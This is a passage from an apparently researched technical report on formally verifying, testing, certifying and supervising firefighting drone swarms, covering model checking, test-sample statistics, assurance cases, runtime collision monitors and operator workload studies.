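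A model that leaves out the drones' positions has fewer states, but it can still have too many to check one by one. Suppose each drone is always doing one of five things: searching, flying to a fire, dropping water, refilling or charging. Twenty drones then have 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, joint states. At a million states a second, a program would need about three years to visit them all.

If the drones are identical, engineers can instead record only how many are in each state. The number of possible records is

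$$\binom{20+5-1}{5-1} = \binom{24}{4} = 10{,}626$$

which takes about a hundredth of a second to search at the same speed. This method is called counting abstraction. The table compares drones that have only these five states with drones that have the 200 states of a robot on the smallest grid.

| Drones | 5 states, each drone tracked | 5 states, counted | 200 states, each drone tracked | 200 states, counted |
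|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 40,000 | 20,100 |
| 3 | 125 | 35 | 8 million | 1.4 million |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 10,626 | 1.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

Counting works well only when each robot has few states, so engineers usually leave out position. In the earlier example, a patch of fire goes out only if four drones drop their water on it together. A count of four drones dropping water doesn't show whether they are all at the same patch or at four different patches, in which case no patch goes out.

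The counts also don't record which drone is doing what. If three drones are always charging, the count is the same whether the drones take turns or the same three stay on the ground while another flies until its battery is empty. Engineers therefore can't use these counts to prove that every drone eventually recharges.

### Chance and large numbers

Counting the robots in each state makes it manageable to verify swarms of hundreds. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used this method with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to study robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. The robots have five states: searching, grabbing, depositing, going home without food and resting. Each item of food brings the swarm 250 units of energy, and each second of searching uses 50 units of a robot's energy.

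One check covered swarms of every size from 100 to 500 robots as food became scarcer over time. The swarm's total energy started at 2 million units and stayed above 1.9 million at every size. No set of test runs could establish this for every size, but the result applies only to the model.

Another check covered swarms of 100 to 500 robots and chances of finding food from 0 to 1. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the swarm's energy would stay at or above its starting level after the first 2,000 seconds. The model calculates the average number of robots that change state at each step, so the only randomness seems to be in the choice of settings. If so, 0.59 is the share of settings that meet the energy condition, not the chance that a particular swarm will meet it.

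Konur and colleagues also rounded the number of robots in each state to a whole number, which can hide rare events. If each of 100 drones has a 0.4% chance of finding a fire in a given minute, they average 0.4 finds per minute. A model that rounds this to zero will never include a find. The team left out collision avoidance too, although interference between robots limits the useful size of many foraging swarms.

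In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt analysed drones that search for a target at an unknown location. Besides exhaustive checking, they used statistical model checking, which runs a model many times at random and estimates how often a property holds. By a standard formula, about 18,400 runs give an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of drones. The estimate does not prove that the property always holds, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 missions would have an 83% chance of not appearing in any of those runs.

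### Proofs for every swarm size

A fire service may buy 20 drones, add 10 more later and lose three in a fire. A proof that covers only a swarm of 20 would then no longer apply. In parameterised verification, researchers try to prove a property for every number of robots at once.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, simplify the count further. They track the few robots that the property mentions and replace all the others with a list of the states that at least one of them is in. With five states, there are 31 possible lists (2⁵ − 1), whether the swarm has 20 drones or 20,000. Checking a property of a single drone then involves at most 155 combinations (5 × 31), not counting the states of the environment.

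When a robot leaves a state, the list doesn't show whether it was the last one there, so the model allows both possibilities. Every run of a real swarm therefore has a matching run in the small model. If the property holds in the small model, it holds for all larger swarms.

A failure in the small model doesn't prove that a real swarm can fail, because the model also allows runs that no real swarm could produce. In one such run, drones keep leaving the refill station for ever, though none arrive and the station never becomes empty. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore also look for a cutoff, a number of robots large enough that checking a swarm of that size gives the answer for larger ones.

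They applied the method to the alpha algorithm. The swarm could have any number of robots, but the results apply only to an area of fixed size, represented as a grid. All the robots started in one square, and several could share a square without colliding. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a procedure that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for the swarms and properties it covers, and demonstrates it on the beta algorithm.

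In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) extended the approach to robots that act partly at random and tested it on foraging. Their later paper, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, also allows several types of robot, each in any number, which would suit a fire swarm with scouts and water carriers. They tested this version on robots moving along a track, foraging robots and the jamming of a radio channel.

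The general problem is undecidable, so no program can answer every such question correctly. Lomuscio and Pirovano therefore offer a procedure that sometimes ends without an answer. Their model, like that of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, includes every possible run and some impossible ones, so if drones reach the fire with a probability of at least 90% even in the model's worst case, they do so in a swarm of any size. Lomuscio and Pirovano also cite work, some of it their own, that covers robots with faults, as verifying a fire swarm would require.

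### Equations for the average

Engineers can also replace the counts with equations for the share of robots in each state. These are called mean-field equations:

$$\dot{x}_k = \sum_{j\ne k}\big(x_j\,q_{jk}(x) - x_k\,q_{kj}(x)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of robots in state $k$, and $q_{jk}$ is the rate at which a robot in state $j$ moves to state $k$. This rate may depend on all the shares. A model with five states needs five equations, however many robots there are. The equations for voting and recruitment in earlier sections have this form.

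Mean-field equations can lead to complete proofs about a swarm's average behaviour. In the recruitment example, if drones recruit at twice the rate they leave, the share of drones at the fire rises when it is between zero and one half and falls when it is above one half. It therefore always settles at one half, as long as at least one drone starts at the fire.

For a small swarm, the conclusion is wrong. Drones leave at random, so sooner or later they all happen to leave before recruiting replacements, and none are left to recruit more. A model that counts the drones at the fire has only 21 states for a swarm of 20, so we can calculate exactly how long this takes on average. If drones stay for ten minutes on average and ten are there at the start, the last one leaves after about 11 hours on average. With 100 drones, half of them at the fire at the start, this takes more than 2,000 years.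 The equation is therefore reliable for the larger swarm but not for 20 drones on a long mission.

In a large swarm, the actual shares generally stay close to the equations over a fixed period, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. This assumes that each robot is equally likely to meet any other, which isn't true of drones on opposite sides of a ridge.

Researchers can combine this analysis of the group with an analysis of the individual robots. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists one such combined analysis, of a foraging swarm in which three robots have to carry each object. Water drops that need several robots pose a similar problem.

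### Clocks that run continuously

Grids and counts leave out how speed, distance and time change from moment to moment. A hybrid model combines these continuous quantities with sudden changes, such as a switch from searching to returning. A program then calculates a region that contains every value the quantities could reach, instead of following one run.

*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to robots that come to flash in unison, much like the robots in the previous section that detect failed neighbours. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets it to 0. Every other robot then multiplies its clock value by a constant, such as 1.3, or resets its clock if the result would reach 1.

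Suppose two robots' clocks start at 0 and 0.5. The second robot flashes half a cycle later, when the first robot's clock has reached 0.5, and the first robot's clock jumps to 0.65. The difference between the clocks changes with every flash until the ninth, when both reset together and stay synchronised.

With their first models, Schupp and colleagues could analyse at most seven robots. After several improvements, they could prove that 280 robots synchronise, and the proof took just under four minutes to compute. But this proof requires the exact starting value of every clock. The rule involves no chance, so a proof from one exact start covers little more than a single accurate simulation. When they specified the starting values only to within 0.01, the program still proved that two robots synchronise, but it reached no answer for three within a minute.

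It is impossible to prove that the robots synchronise from every possible start, because from some starts they never do. If two robots start at 0 and about 0.565, each flash swaps their values, and they flash alternately for ever. A tester would almost certainly never see this, because each flash multiplies any deviation from these values by 1.3. A deviation of one thousandth ends the alternation after about two dozen flashes. Engineers would therefore do better to prove that the robots synchronise from all starts except a very narrow range.

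The model in this study includes the robots' continuous clocks but not their movement. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning Emergent Behaviors in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2015) covers both continuous robot dynamics and control programs, and demonstrates its method on a simple case of robots reaching agreement. A model of drones in gusty wind would need several continuous quantities for each drone, such as position and velocity in three dimensions.

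### What learned policies add

These results all concern rules that people wrote, often as a short list of states and transitions that a model checker can use directly. A neural network doesn't provide such a list. If it has only eight yes-or-no inputs, engineers can still write out its response to all 256 combinations. But a black-and-white image of only 64 by 64 pixels has about 10¹²³³ possible versions, which is too many to list.

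Verification programs for neural networks therefore calculate limits on the output for whole ranges of inputs. These limits are often too wide, because the simplest methods treat related quantities as independent. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a program that treats the two copies separately gives a range from −1 to 1. In a swarm, one drone's output affects what its neighbours sense next, so the ranges widen with every step. If they grow by 10% a step, after 50 steps they are 117 times as wide, which is too wide to be useful.

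Cameras also make it hard to specify what must be proved. To prove that a drone recognises every fire, engineers would need a formula that separates images of fire from all other images, and if they could write one, they would hardly need a learned policy for the task.

A more practical approach is to let a simple written rule override the network. For instance, a drone could brake whenever its speed towards a neighbour exceeds the limit in the flocking rule of Vásárhelyi and colleagues. Engineers then only have to prove that this rule prevents collisions whatever the network does. Such a proof establishes safety but not liveness, because drones that brake all the time could avoid collisions and still never reach a fire.

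Learning methods and language models can also produce controllers that are easier to check, such as AutoMoDe's combinations of modules or behaviour trees. CommandSwarm checks a single tree, but a model checker could also search for cases in which several drones running the same tree block one another. Engineers would have to repeat the proof after any retraining and for every new tree.

### The model and the robots

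A proof applies to a model, so real robots can still violate the property. The result also depends on the model's assumptions. Dixon and colleagues found that two modelled robots always reconnected when they moved at the same time, but not always when they took turns or moved at different rates. They decided that simultaneous movement was closer to reality, because the real robots check their connections several times during each movement step and so react at almost the same time. They had initially expected different rates to be the most realistic assumption, since no two robots run at exactly the same speed.

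That argument is reasonable for their robots, but only measurements can confirm it. When messages between drones are delayed or lost, one drone may react long before another, so the swarm could be closer to the versions in which even two robots lost each other for good.

Dixon, in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, mentions another difference. The alpha algorithm is meant for robots whose radio range is longer than the distance at which they avoid one another, which is longer than a single step, but the model initially made all three equal. Correcting this would take a finer grid and therefore many more states.

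Counterexamples are less vulnerable to this objection, because engineers can try them out. Dixon and colleagues copied the settings of their three-robot failures into a simulation without the small grid and saw the same kinds of failure. A test team could also place three real drones in the starting positions and see whether one gets left behind. If one does, the team has found a design error that random testing might have missed. If none does, the model differs from the drones in some way that matters, and the team should find out how before relying on any proof based on the model.

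Dixon therefore presents verification as an aid to experiments and simulations, not a replacement for them. A vendor that advertises a "proven" swarm should be able to provide the exact formula that was proved, the number of drones the proof covers and the conditions included in the model. If those conditions don't include lost messages, the proof doesn't cover a drone that loses contact when it flies behind a ridge.

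## What tests and records can justify using a swarm?

Tests expose real drones to wind, ridges and lost messages that a model may leave out. Successful tests are stronger evidence when there are more of them and when they closely resemble real missions.

### Three thousand flawless missions

Suppose a swarm fails on a share $p$ of its missions, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. It then completes $n$ missions without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this probability is below 5%, testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below $p$. The number of missions they need is

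$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Supporting a claim that the swarm fails less than once in 1,000 missions takes 2,995 missions without a failure, or more than eight years of testing at one mission a day. For a limit of 1 in 100, it takes 299 missions without a failure. If one mission fails, the 1-in-1,000 claim requires about 4,740 missions in total. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use the same rule of thumb to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial had it.

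The rule assumes independent missions, but failures often cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. Suppose a fire swarm always fails in a certain kind of wind, which blows on one day in 20. A team that flies 30 missions a day for ten days has a 60% chance of never meeting that wind. In that case it would report 300 missions without a failure and claim a failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is 5%.

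Salako and Zhao also show that a flawless record can sometimes justify less confidence than one with some failures. If successes come in long streaks, an unbroken streak may only mean that bad conditions haven't arrived yet. An isolated failure at least shows that the swarm can recover by the next mission.

Evidence from proofs and simulations can reduce the number of test missions needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method that combines earlier confidence with test results and makes the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else. If the earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, about 830 independent, failure-free missions then justify 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the earlier confidence is only 50%, about 3,270 missions are needed, which is no fewer than testing alone would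 require.

A flawless record is also weaker evidence if developers have tuned the system to pass, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes into account. A fire detector that raises the alarm at everything will never miss a fire, so a test of missed fires also needs a limit on false alarms.

### Why fires are hard to sample

Even 3,000 typical missions include few in extreme conditions, when a missed fire does the most damage. If one mission in 100 takes place in extreme wind, the tests include about 30 such missions. Even if all 30 succeed, they only show that the failure rate in such wind is below about 10%. In practice, the tests would probably include none, because a fire crew can't safely light a test fire on a day when it might escape.

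Researchers rarely test swarms outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent research papers on swarms and other multi-robot systems. Only 8% included outdoor experiments, and only 1% included outdoor flights of more than three drones. Testers can simulate missions they have not flown, but they first need to compare the simulations with real flights.

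Tests also have to cover the number of drones. Vega and colleagues found that adding robots doesn't necessarily fix a swarm that fails to form its pattern, because speed, turning rate and sensors matter too. With unsuitable speeds and turning rates, their simulated robots either collided in clusters or split into separate groups.

In the earlier recruitment example, no drones stayed at the fire in a swarm of 20, but about 23 stayed in a swarm of 45. A fire service that buys more drones should therefore repeat the tests of group behaviour, but it need not repeat the tests of each drone's brakes and sensors. It should also test the smaller swarm that would remain after losses.

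### Five robots and a fire exit

Engineers can also compare a formal model, simulations and physical robots on the same task, since each method has different weaknesses. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this a corroborative approach. They tried it with five wheeled robots, each 25 cm across, in a model cloakroom 3.7 metres square. The robots wander at random until they find one of three carriers, then lift it from below and take it to a strip along one wall.

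A fire exit lies on the other side of the room. No robot may enter the red zone in front of it, and at most one at a time may enter the amber zone around the red one. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery strip for more than ten seconds. This allows up to four stationary robots in a swarm of 50 but none in a swarm of five, so the rule becomes stricter as the swarm shrinks.

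Abeywickrama and colleagues studied the swarm in four ways:

- A simple simulation, in which robots always recognise objects correctly, ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds.
- A detailed simulation, with friction, collisions and noise, ran ten trials using the same code as the physical robots.
- A formal model tracked how likely robots were to be searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something. The team filled it with averages from the simulations and checked about 55 properties with PRISM, the probabilistic model checker mentioned in the previous section.
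- Five physical robots performed five trials while external cameras recorded their positions.

Robots entered the red zone in both simulations and in the physical trials, and the model checker produced a sequence of steps that led there. The methods gave different results for how long robots stayed. In the formal model, a robot was in the red zone at 7% of time steps when the model used data from the simple simulation, and at 23% when it used data from the detailed one. The table compares the detailed simulation with the physical robots.

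| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation (s) | Physical robots (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 | 73 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 | 44 |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 | 80 |

The detailed simulation correctly predicted that robots would break the rule, but it understated the time, in one case by a factor of four. Some of the difference could be due to chance, because there were few trials. The cameras also lost track of robots, for instance when they were underneath carriers, so 10% to 21% of the position data was missing.

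The formal model's agreement with the simulations is weaker evidence for the approach than it might seem, because the model used data from those simulations and so was unlikely to contradict them. A short calculation could also have predicted the violation. The robots were not programmed to avoid the exit, and the red zone covers about 11% of the floor, so if five robots were scattered at random, at least one would be in it 46% of the time.

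Abeywickrama and colleagues did find a less obvious problem using the model. In the simple simulation, robots avoided obstacles more often than they worked, which could lead to livelock, where robots keep moving but make no progress. The researchers propose random time limits on avoidance and a radio beacon at the exit that signals robots to stay away. They would then repeat all the checks on the changed swarm.

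### Building an assurance case

A fire service also needs an argument that connects such results to a decision. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for building one for a swarm, adapted from guidance on machine learning. It has six stages, and engineers return to earlier ones when they find a problem:

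1. Scope: engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards, including how one robot's fault could spread through its neighbours. They then list the safety requirements for the whole swarm.
2. Requirements: they turn the hazards into measurable limits for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case. In a cloakroom, for example, robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. A safety expert reviews the limits, and a simulation checks whether they are realistic.
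3. Data: the engineers decide which conditions the tests must include, what information each robot may have and how to measure success. They record their assumptions.
4. Behaviour: they write or evolve the rules for individual robots, test whether the group does its job and log the reasons for their choices.
5. Verification: they choose a method for each requirement. Simulated or physical tests suit a broken wheel, whereas a probabilistic model suits the limit on stationary robots. The results go into a verification log.
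6. Deployment: they list the likely differences between the tests and everyday use. They then test the finished swarm in realistic conditions, with a way to shut down all the robots in an emergency.

Each stage supplies part of the argument, which the engineers draw as a diagram linking claims to evidence. They have to update the diagram when the software changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites a tool by Abeywickrama that automatically converts PRISM's results into such diagrams.

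A numerical limit can still be impossible to test. One of the cloakroom requirements is that high-impact collisions increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Another allows fewer than one such collision a day, and measuring a 0.1% change in something so rare would take millions of days. A maximum number of collisions with faulty robots would be much easier to check. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet worked through the whole process for one system, and suggest fire monitoring as a future case.

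### Keeping drones out of a helicopter's way

Suppose a fire service requires that no drone enters a corridor reserved for crewed aircraft. At the scoping stage, engineers name the hazard, a collision with a helicopter. They then define the corridor's edges and height, say how fast drones must leave if someone moves it, and require the rule to hold when a drone loses radio contact. To stay out, each drone must start braking at a distance

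$$b = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

from the edge, where $v$ is its speed, $t$ its reaction time, $a$ the rate at which it slows down and $e$ the error in its position. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, braking at 2 m/s² and an error of 5 metres, the drone needs 125 metres.

The table gives example tests and thresholds for this requirement.

| Test | Pass criterion | Record |
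|---|---|---|
| Proof of the braking rule | Every modelled drone stops outside the corridor, for all speeds, winds and delays in the model | Exact formula, assumptions and software version |
| Braking flights with one drone in the strongest permitted wind | The drone stops within 120 metres on 59 flights in a row | Position, speed and wind |
| Simulated missions with lost messages, faulty drones and a corridor that moves | No entry in 2,995 missions at each planned swarm size | Settings and flight paths of every run |
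| Field missions beside an imaginary corridor, with no crewed aircraft nearby | No entry in 59 missions, and the drones deliver an agreed amount of water | Flight paths from an independent tracker, and every drone's log |

A swarm cannot pass the test by staying on the ground, because it has to meet the water target. But 59 flawless field missions only show a failure rate below 5%, which no helicopter crew should accept. The case for using the swarm therefore depends mainly on the proof and the braking flights, and engineers use the field missions to check the assumptions behind both. If a drone enters the corridor and the engineers change the software, they have to restart the count of flawless missions, because the earlier ones tested a different version.

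A braking rule cannot stop a drone with failed motors from drifting into the corridor as it falls. The assurance case must address that hazard separately, for example with a wider buffer or an automatic warning to the pilot. Such gaps are common in assurance cases for robots. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a nuclear inspection project that combined model checking, simulation and monitoring, but it still lists acceptable assurance as an open problem.

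### Limits that apply during the flight

Engineers can also limit harm while the swarm is flying. A geofence is a boundary that the flight software prevents a drone from crossing, and a minimum separation keeps drones apart. Engineers don't have to predict what pattern the group will form, because both limits apply to each drone in any pattern. These limits can prevent collisions, but they don't stop the swarm from circling a hot rock.

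Phillips and colleagues tested such a monitor outdoors on eight drones. Twice a second, each drone calculates a box containing the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its position and speed. It broadcasts the box to the others. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers until an operator gives the all-clear. In the test, the team ordered all the drones to fly to the same point.

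The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, although about 40% of the messages never arrived. If the 140 attempts were independent, the rate of missed collisions is below about 2%. But they may not be independent, because drones on the same flight share wind and radio conditions, and only six flights used all eight drones. Six flights without a failure, by themselves, only show that fewer than 39% of such flights would fail.

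Lost messages limit what the monitor can guarantee. Phillips and colleagues calculate a 99% chance that at least one of five messages arrives, but they count messages up to the moment of impact. If a drone needs two seconds to stop, only the four messages from the first two seconds help, and the chance falls to 97%. A ridge could block all of the messages.

The monitor can also stop the swarm from doing its job. If the drones have too little time to calculate their boxes, the boxes are too large and overlap even when no collision is likely. Each false alarm leaves drones hovering and draining their batteries. A larger swarm also sends more messages. The drones' computers could handle boxes from almost 4,000 drones, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to become overloaded long before that.

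Even sensible operating limits can greatly reduce the water a swarm delivers to a fire. Ausonio and colleagues imagine a platform that services a drone every three seconds and delivers 400 litres a minute. If a separation rule required ten seconds between landings, it would deliver only 120 litres a minute. In a valley 600 metres wide, a 200-metre helicopter corridor with a 125-metre buffer on each side would leave the drones a quarter of the width. Engineers therefore need to test the swarm on its task with the limits in force.

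Stopping isn't always the safest response either, because a drone inside the helicopter corridor should leave it rather than hover there. The monitor's records can show how often each limit took effect. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) proposes monitoring a swarm at three levels and turning the results into evidence that others can audit. Larger physical tests are still to come.

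### Ten questions before take-off

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) suggests ten questions that engineers should answer before using a swarm outside the laboratory. Four cover whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone can analyse a failure afterwards, and whether users can intervene. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, each for a single robot and for the whole swarm. The fire examples in the table are not from the paper.

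| Risk | One drone | The whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | It crashes and its battery ignites dry brush | Drones crowd the air above a ground crew |
| Unsafe behaviour | It reports a hot rock as a fire | All the drones leave a fire that smoke has hidden |
| Security | Somebody reprograms it | False reports draw the drones away from a real fire |

Hunt and Hauert apply the questions to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that look for pollution in a harbour. Each robot could carry a "black box" that stores its recent sensor readings, messages and actions. An operator could broadcast a stop message, which the robots would pass on before gathering for collection. Robots with serious faults would switch themselves off.

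Floating robots can switch off safely, but a drone in the air would fall, so a fire service has to choose a different safe response, such as landing on bare ground, and test whether a stop message reaches every drone. The checklist, which Hunt and Hauert present as a starting point, helps people notice risks but doesn't specify how much evidence an answer needs.

Recent standards can supply some of the missing criteria, mostly for individual drones and their operation. *New International Standard for Uncrewed Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems Issued* (2025), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), announces ISO 15964, which covers systems that keep drones from colliding. *A new milestone for European drone standards* (2026), from Estonia's standards body (EVS), describes a European product standard that turns legal rules for drones into testable requirements. ISO's *Uncrewed aircraft systems*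 (2026) sets out procedures for safe commercial flights, including requirements for the control link.

Standards for robots in general are less advanced. ISO's *Robotics*, a set of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, is still a working draft. IET's *Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment* reports that work continues on another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Abeywickrama and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing ISO robot standards covered individual robots but not the safety of a swarm's emergent behaviour. The published summaries of the newer documents don't mention tests of emergent behaviour either, so for now a fire service and its supplier have to write their own pass criteria for such tests.

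## How can people supervise a swarm, and what do the rules require?

Even a well-tested swarm needs someone to decide which valley it protects and when it must make way for a helicopter. How many drones one person can supervise depends mainly on how much each command covers. If each drone can work alone for a time $t_n$ and then needs attention for a time $t_i$, one person can look after at most

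$$n = 1+\frac{t_n}{t_i}$$

drones. With a minute of independent work and ten seconds of attention, the limit is seven. Commands to the whole group avoid this limit, because they take the same effort for seven drones as for 70.

### Five ways to steer

The table compares the main kinds of command.

| Command | Example at a fire | Workload | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | Protect the eastern ridge first | Low | Small if the goal stays valid for several minutes |
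| Mark an area | Keep away from a ground crew | Moderate, because someone must update the map | Serious if the crew moves |
| Steer a few drones | Fly three drones and let the others follow | High | Large, because the change spreads from drone to drone |
| Switch behaviour | Stop searching and gather | Low, if the operator knows what the group will do next | Some drones follow the old rule for a while |
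| Recall all | Return to the stations | Low | Dangerous if an aircraft is approaching |

If a swarm averages its values, an operator can steer it by controlling a few drones, just as a single faulty drone can mislead it. The faulty drone in the earlier example took 14 rounds to move the other 19 halfway towards its value, but an operator who controls five of the 20 can move the other 15 halfway in three rounds. An attacker could use the same method, so drones should accept steering commands only with a valid signature.

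Kolling (2017) contrasts remote control of a swarm with control by someone among the robots. Remote control depends on communication infrastructure and adds a central element. A firefighter near the drones needs less infrastructure but may be able to reach only some of them.

Al-Husseini and colleagues classify systems by how much the machines can do without a person. With a human "in the loop", a drone needs approval before it acts. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself, reports what it is doing and accepts guidance. With a human "out of the loop", it works independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. A fire service can combine these, for example by letting drones search freely but requiring approval for water drops.

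### When a second command makes things worse

Swarms often need time to settle after a command. Neglect benevolence is the benefit of leaving a swarm alone during that time (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012, *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*). Neglect tolerance, an older term, is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance suffers.

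Suppose an operator orders 20 drones to fly north at 20 metres per second. Compass errors send half of them 60° too far west and half 60° too far east. Every two seconds, the drones compare headings with their neighbours, which halves the error. If the operator waits 12 seconds, the drones travel 213 metres north, and the two halves end up 148 metres apart.

An impatient operator sees the drones separating and repeats the order after four seconds and again after eight. Each time, the drones steer by their faulty compasses again and the error returns to 60°. After 12 seconds, the drones are only 164 metres further north, and the two halves of the swarm are 328 metres apart. If their radios reach only 300 metres, the halves have lost contact and can no longer correct each other.

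Walker and colleagues tested a similar situation with 21 volunteers, who each steered 40 simulated robots around an area 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. Each volunteer did the task with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions.

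| Condition | Targets found | Commands sent | Connectivity (higher means better connected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay and predictive display | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

With a delay, operators sent fewer commands and their swarms stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. But the operators also found fewer targets, so the better connection didn't make up for the delay. The experiment didn't vary the waiting time separately, so it doesn't show how long an operator should wait. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* defines the idea formally and addresses how to calculate the best moment for the next command.

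The predictive display recovered most of the loss. A fire swarm's display could also show whether the drones are still settling, which might discourage an operator from repeating an order. Waiting for them to settle is wrong in an emergency, though, because a drone in a helicopter's path has to move at once.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known field evidence on supervision comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms in towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two commanders during the programme's final exercise in November 2021. The commanders worked alone in separate shifts, directing ground robots and drones, but shared the last shift.

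The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could select a building and order a survey of it. A central program then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. This was a centrally tasked fleet by the definitions used so far, although the researchers call it a swarm.

Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3%) reached this level.

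Some periods were more difficult than the average suggests. On a day with important visitors, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. That fell to about 5% for the rest of the shift. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the mobile network kept failing.

Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one added to their workload. One also described "flying blind" when the displayed positions were at least half a minute old, which is long enough for a drone at 72 km/h to fly 600 metres.

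The result is weaker than the paper's "Yes!" suggests. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The team couldn't measure visual workload, which is probably a large part of the job, so it used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and speech data were missing from some shifts.

The figure of 100 robots also needs qualification. On the visitors' day, one commander used 103 different vehicles over two hours, but the team had only 91 physical ones, so at least 12 were simulated. For the largest shift, the team set out 140 physical vehicles, and two commanders shared the work.

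The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for hazards and managed the equipment. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team with five human roles, including an engineer who monitored the network and the robots' condition. The robots in Adams and colleagues' study also looked for printed tags, which are easier to identify than a fire behind smoke. The study still supports the narrower claim that a trained commander with a support team can direct dozens of physical vehicles when software handles most of the details.

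In DARPA's underground challenge, a team that had planned for full autonomy found that it still needed a human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that the supervisor noticed robots giving wrong locations for objects. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the team added robots, until improvements to the display reduced it.

Seneca's firefighting drones are meant to work in groups of five, with a person choosing the target. If each drone makes a round trip every six minutes, someone who approves every water drop has 72 seconds per decision. With 120 drones, the same person would have three seconds, which is too little time to check whether anyone is standing below. An operator of the larger group would instead have to approve all drops within an area for a given period, and rely on the drones to detect people who enter that area.

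### What should "stop" mean?

Drones can't safely switch off in the air, so a swarm needs separate commands for holding position, leaving an area, returning and landing, and another that forbids water drops. The right response depends on the drone's situation.

| Situation | Poor response | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Out of contact | Carry on with the last order | Leave by an agreed route once permission expires |
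| Too little power to return | Fly home until the battery is empty | Land on the nearest clear ground |
| Above people | Land or release water on the spot | Move sideways to clear ground first |

A drone that has lost contact can't receive a stop command, so its permission to work should expire unless the control station renews it. If permission lasts two minutes, a drone at 20 metres per second can fly 2.4 km after losing contact. A shorter period limits the danger but makes drones more likely to stop work when a ridge blocks the signal. Drones that relay commands should also number them, so that an old order to continue doesn't cancel a newer order to stop if it arrives late.

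A drone needs to check its battery before it obeys a recall. From 5 km away, the flight home takes just over four minutes at 72 km/h, so a drone with three minutes of power has to land elsewhere. If it is also above people, it should use its remaining power to get clear of them, even if it then crashes.

A recall can fail even if every radio works, because drones can run out of power while waiting to land. If 100 drones return to a station that can land one every three seconds, the last one waits about five minutes. If landings have to be ten seconds apart, it waits nearly 17 minutes. Most of the OFFSET drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes in total. The drones with the least power left should land first, and the service should prepare extra landing sites.

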